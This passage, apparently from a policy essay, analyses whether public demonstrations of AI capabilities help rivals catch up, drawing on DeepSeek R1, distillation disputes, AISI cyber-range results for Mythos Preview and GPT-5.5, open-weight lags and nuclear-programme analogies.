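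If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. Guo and colleagues think V3-Base could solve some because its training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and would presumably have built it even if o1 had not existed, since every developer was training larger base models.

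The other ingredients were also older than o1-preview. DeepSeek's researchers had published their reinforcement learning method in early 2024, a version of a 2017 technique that needed less computing power. Other researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when asked to work step by step. By September 2024, DeepSeek already had a suitable training method and was about to have a strong enough base model. It may have lacked a reason to spend heavily on combining them until o1-preview appeared. The nearest parallel is the Soviet Union's expansion of its bomb programme in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

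We don't know whether this is what happened. The paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding correct answers is enough to produce long chains of thought, but the passage gives no date. DeepSeek was working in parallel with OpenAI if they showed this before September 2024, but if they did so later, the news may have prompted the experiment.

Several other developers also released reasoning models within months of o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, suggests this may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories see a breakthrough, realise they can do the same, and put more effort into it. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic, another American developer, reproduced the result about two weeks after the announcement. If this is true, Anthropic must have had most of the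 parts already, because two weeks is very little time to invent and test a new kind of training.

Such a rumour is a reminder that AI researchers talk to each other and change employers, taking much of what they know with them. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so staff movement probably contributed less to R1 than to its American counterparts.

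The same essay describes a case closer to a bare existence proof. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins much better than earlier programs had. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computing power. The team knew the general outline of DeepMind's design but not the details, because DeepMind didn't publish them until the day the team published its own. Seven months is quick for a small group, and the demonstration plausibly helped, though the outline must have helped too.

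### Whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs

Rivals can question a released AI model and train their own models on its answers, which they could not do with the Mike device. This practice, known as distillation, is closer to using stolen design information than to learning that a capability is possible. If DeepSeek distilled o1, the four months it took to match o1 are weak evidence of how much existence proofs help.

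Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and electronic books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of V3-Base's training.

The denial comes from the company under suspicion, but the paper also contains better evidence. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and another, R1, on thousands of worked examples as well. If copied reasoning had been the main source of R1's ability, R1-Zero should have done much worse. But it scored 77.9 per cent on the mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 for R1. DeepSeek also described the recipe in enough detail for others to try it on a different base model, so a false account would risk being exposed. OpenAI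 had hidden o1's chains of thought, which left less to copy.

Distillation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of R1's skill at reasoning, though text from OpenAI's models on the web may have made V3-Base a better starting point. Published research explains much of DeepSeek's speed. How much the existence proof contributed depends on how long DeepSeek would otherwise have waited to try reinforcement learning on this scale, and there is no public record to judge that from.

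Distillation has since become harder to rule out. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to the Epoch AI essay, MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At roughly 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, that is 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. The essay's guess, based on patchy evidence, is that distillation lets a developer match a rival with several times less computing power.

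Some analysts look for distillation by comparing the words that different models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek first trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's. But Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's, and is unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve. Models that learn from the same web pages will also overuse some of the same words, even if no one copied deliberately.

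### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. One test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The network has no active defenders, so finishing the test doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

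Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI found that it was the first model to finish all 32 steps of a hacking test. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May that AISI had seen GPT-5.5 finish the same test in 2 of 10 attempts, and that the head start promised to defenders of computer systems was disappearing faster than expected.

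The difference between three successes and two means little, because a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would succeed no more than twice in about 38 per cent of sets of ten attempts. In later testing, AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also finished a second simulated network that no model had completed before. Anthropic may therefore have kept a lead, but OpenAI had clearly reached the capability that made Mythos Preview famous.

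OpenAI cannot have matched Mythos Preview by imitating it. Even if Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview on 1 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 22 days later. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a training run, and a developer would first have to decide what to copy and work out how. A model begun in response on 1 April could hardly have appeared before July. OpenAI must therefore have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Mythos Preview became public, and the news can at most have affected when OpenAI released the model, how it restricted access, or what it chose to test.

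Before the announcement, OpenAI might have heard through gossip that Anthropic had something impressive. That would make the case resemble the Soviet intelligence of 1942, but any effect would have come from the gossip rather than the announcement.

A gap too short for anyone to have responded to the news is evidence against the news having had an effect. The Soviet government ordered work on its layered bomb in 1950, before Mike, but someone who knew only that the bomb came nine months after Mike, in August 1953, might take it for a rapid reply. R1's four-month gap is long enough for a response if the base model was nearly ready, but short enough that parallel work is also plausible.

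Epoch AI reports in a review of the public evidence that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, since GPT-5.5 was about as capable on a range of tests and its release caused no catastrophe. The similarity between the two models shows that one company's decision to restrict a model could not keep the capability scarce for long, though it doesn't establish how dangerous either model is.

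### How far open-weight models lag behind

GPT-5.5 came from a company with about as many resources as Anthropic. Open-weight models give a better idea of how long a capability takes to reach developers with much less computing power, and then anyone who downloads their models. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models released since January had lagged the best private ones by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

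In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in attacking computer systems, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not adapt its tests to get the most out of them.

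| What the follower matched | Leading model | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level of GPT-4, on one set of programming tasks | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3 405B | Over a year |
| Step-by-step reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Progress through the 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
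| Completing the 32-step attack | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (private) | About 3 weeks at most |

The first row comes from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which also reports that R1 arrived four months after o1-preview. The lag depends on the task as well as the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

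Most of these lags have little to do with existence proofs. By June 2026 nobody needed GLM-5.2's predecessors to know that a somewhat better model was possible, because models had been improving steadily for years. The lags depend on computing power, published research, distillation and the followers' own ideas. Epoch AI guesses that Chinese models have stayed about the same distance behind American ones because the gap in computing power has not changed much.

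Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder for open-weight developers to match than their predecessors were. AISI says its figures do not predict when an open-weight model will match them. An early indication comes from tests that AISI and its American counterpart ran on Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The test used 41 flaws found in part of the Chrome browser, and the American models averaged about 76 per cent. Moonshot knew by then that such a model was possible but had not yet matched the American models.

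The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed. This is plausible because a model trained on a rival's answers can do well on familiar questions without gaining the skill needed for harder ones. Epoch AI similarly warns that distillation can produce models tuned to particular tests, and that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. A follower that distils may therefore appear to have caught up when it has not, so the shortest lags may be longer than they look.

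### Mathematical results from unreleased models

A company can also demonstrate a capability without giving anyone access to the model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave solutions to problems where mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least ten years. The solutions came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI released to customers about a month later.

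Mathematics suits this sort of demonstration because people can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI also published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. He adds that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many others it had tried without success. A rival learned that a model could sometimes solve such problems, and roughly what a success cost, but not the success rate. That rate matters because solving ten problems out of ten would be far more impressive than solving ten out of a thousand.

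Ten proofs are also much less useful for distillation than millions of exchanges. These results come closer than o1-preview did to showing only that a capability was possible, because nobody outside the company could query the model and the finished proofs did not reveal how OpenAI had trained it. In October 2026 OpenAI released another collection of mathematical results from a model it had not made available. It is too soon to see how rivals have responded.

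OpenAI's rivals were already working on mathematics before August. The Epoch AI data list an unreleased Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician, dated 8 May. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that both Anthropic and Google had announced advances in mathematics. If either company publishes comparable proofs in the next few months, this will not show that OpenAI's results prompted them. It would be better evidence if a developer that had paid little attention to mathematics then changed its plans.

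### When a demonstration should matter most

The nuclear cases suggest that news of success helps a rival most when three conditions hold at the same time: the rival doubts that success is possible, it must make a large commitment to find out, and it could finish soon after committing. In the simple funding model, p is low, C is high, and little work remains once pV exceeds C. Stalin's government met the first two conditions when it expanded its programme in August 1945, and the Soviet physicists met the third when they settled on a design in the spring of 1954.

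Ordinary improvements to AI models rarely meet the first condition. Developers have found for years that larger models trained on more data perform better, and they can extend the trend to predict roughly how well the next model will perform. If p is already 0.9, an announcement can raise it only to 1. Predictions from trends sometimes fail, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded its earlier trends for cyber tasks. But a result can surprise an outside tester without surprising the developers, and two companies reached this one at nearly the same time.

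The second condition often fails too. Nobody could test whether a nuclear bomb would work by building a small fraction of one. AI researchers can usually test a new method cheaply on a small model first, and a laboratory that can do this does not need a rival's success to settle its doubts. But as Epoch AI points out, some innovations bring larger gains as training grows, and testing whether a method works at scale takes a great deal of computing power. A developer with few chips might not be able to run the test. It would then learn something from a rival's success that it couldn't have found out for itself, and it could put its chips into one proven method instead of several doubtful ones.

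A demonstration may also show what kind of developer can succeed. Brundage compares R1 to Sputnik, the first satellite, which he thinks proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort. R1 similarly showed what companies with fewer chips than OpenAI could do, and the British bomb of 1952 reportedly changed opinion in France about what a medium-sized country could do. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese developers released open-weight models after R1, and that Baidu named DeepSeek as a reason for abandoning its private approach. R1 influenced how Baidu released its language models, but Baidu was already building them.

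Computing power takes the place of uranium and plutonium in this comparison, but the fit is loose. It does limit followers. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and Epoch AI doubts that copying, distillation and clever research can make up for such a gap. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, as it once tried with Britain to control the world's uranium ore. The differences are mostly to the follower's advantage:

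- A developer can rent chips in another country or smuggle them in, and can use the same chips again for the next model.
- Better methods reduce the amount of computing a given result needs. Epoch AI puts R1's training at about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1's.
- Many followers already own large numbers of chips. A nuclear follower usually had to build its reactor or separation plant after deciding to make a bomb.

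The last difference matters most for the effect of hearing about a rival's success, because an AI developer can move its existing chips to the new task the same week.

Skill may also spread more easily in AI than it did in bomb design, because AI methods exist largely as code, which people can copy exactly. AI models can now write much of that code. AISI has tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can do this reliably, keeping a tool private will do less to stop others from copying it, because anyone who knows that it exists and roughly what it does could ask an agent to build another.

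### The case for keeping quiet, and its costs

The case for withholding news of a capability is that some rival may doubt it is possible, and the news could end that doubt. Ord and Bostrom both recognised this risk, and it was one reason the 1952 panel proposed postponing the Mike test. A developer that followed their reasoning would say nothing about a dangerous new capability until it had a defence against it, or at least until somebody else had demonstrated the capability.

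Brundage's account of AI supports the opposite conclusion. He thinks there is no "secret ingredient" that the United States could protect forever, because any country with enough chips and skilled people will reach the same capabilities. He prefers strict export controls on chips, and cooperation with China on measuring dangerous capabilities and keeping AI systems under human control. That cooperation would be difficult if each side hid what its models could do.

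AISI's work gives a more immediate reason to publish. It describes the lag between the best private models and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the private models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have something as good. Once developers release a model's weights, they cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have a fixed period to work in, and they need to know what is coming before they can start.

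A little arithmetic shows how the two arguments interact. Suppose that an open-weight model would match a private one L months after the private model first existed, if the developer announced it at once. The developer instead waits d months. Let f be the share of that delay that carries over to the rivals, from 0 if they are working independently to 1 if they do nothing until they hear the news. The match then comes after L + fd months, and the public has had

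L − (1 − f)d

months of warning. With L = 6 and d = 3, the results are:

| Rivals' dependence on the news | Months until the match | Months of public warning |
|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Half (f = 0.5) | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Complete (f = 1) | 9 | 6 |

In this example, silence never gives the public more warning than an immediate announcement would. It can only delay rivals in matching the capability, and it doesn't delay them if they are working in parallel. For GPT-5.5, f must have been close to 0. Silence about o1 might have caused a longer delay, at least if DeepSeek was reacting to o1.

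The developer can improve on these results by telling defenders and governments privately on the first day, which would give them the whole 6 to 9 months in the middle column. This is the most persuasive case for delay, but it depends on many people keeping a secret, including employees who may soon work for a competitor. It also leaves out others, such as small companies and the maintainers of minor software, and the public has no say in who is told.

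Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do but limited access to it, and started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. By limiting access, Anthropic made the model harder to distil while still warning everyone about its capabilities. Epoch AI observes that developers make it harder for others to keep up through distillation when they keep their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers. The drawback is that independent researchers cannot check the claims, which makes them easier to dismiss, as sceptics did when they complained that Anthropic was exaggerating.

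Independent testing can answer that complaint, but it also strengthens the existence proof. A rival may discount a company's boasts about its own product, as Heisenberg doubted the first news of Hiroshima, but it will find a government institute's measurements harder to ignore. Evaluators could share detailed results only with governments and publish a general warning, but defenders would then know less about which weaknesses to fix first.

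Developers also choose how much to reveal beyond the fact that they succeeded. In August, OpenAI told its rivals roughly what its proofs had cost, as the US government told the world in 1945 what its bombs had cost. A low figure encourages followers by lowering their estimate of C, and mathematicians would have found the proofs just as convincing without it. But governments would want to know the price to judge how soon many people could use such a capability.

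Silence can reveal secret work, as it did when Flerov noticed that articles on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin. The signal may be weaker in AI, because the leading companies already keep most of their methods private and one more unpublished result would hardly stand out. A sudden change would be more noticeable. If a company that regularly announced its results in mathematics or cyber security stopped doing so while it kept hiring specialists and buying chips, its competitors would probably guess that it had made a breakthrough. They might be wrong, as Flerov was about Germany, and start racing to match something nobody had achieved.
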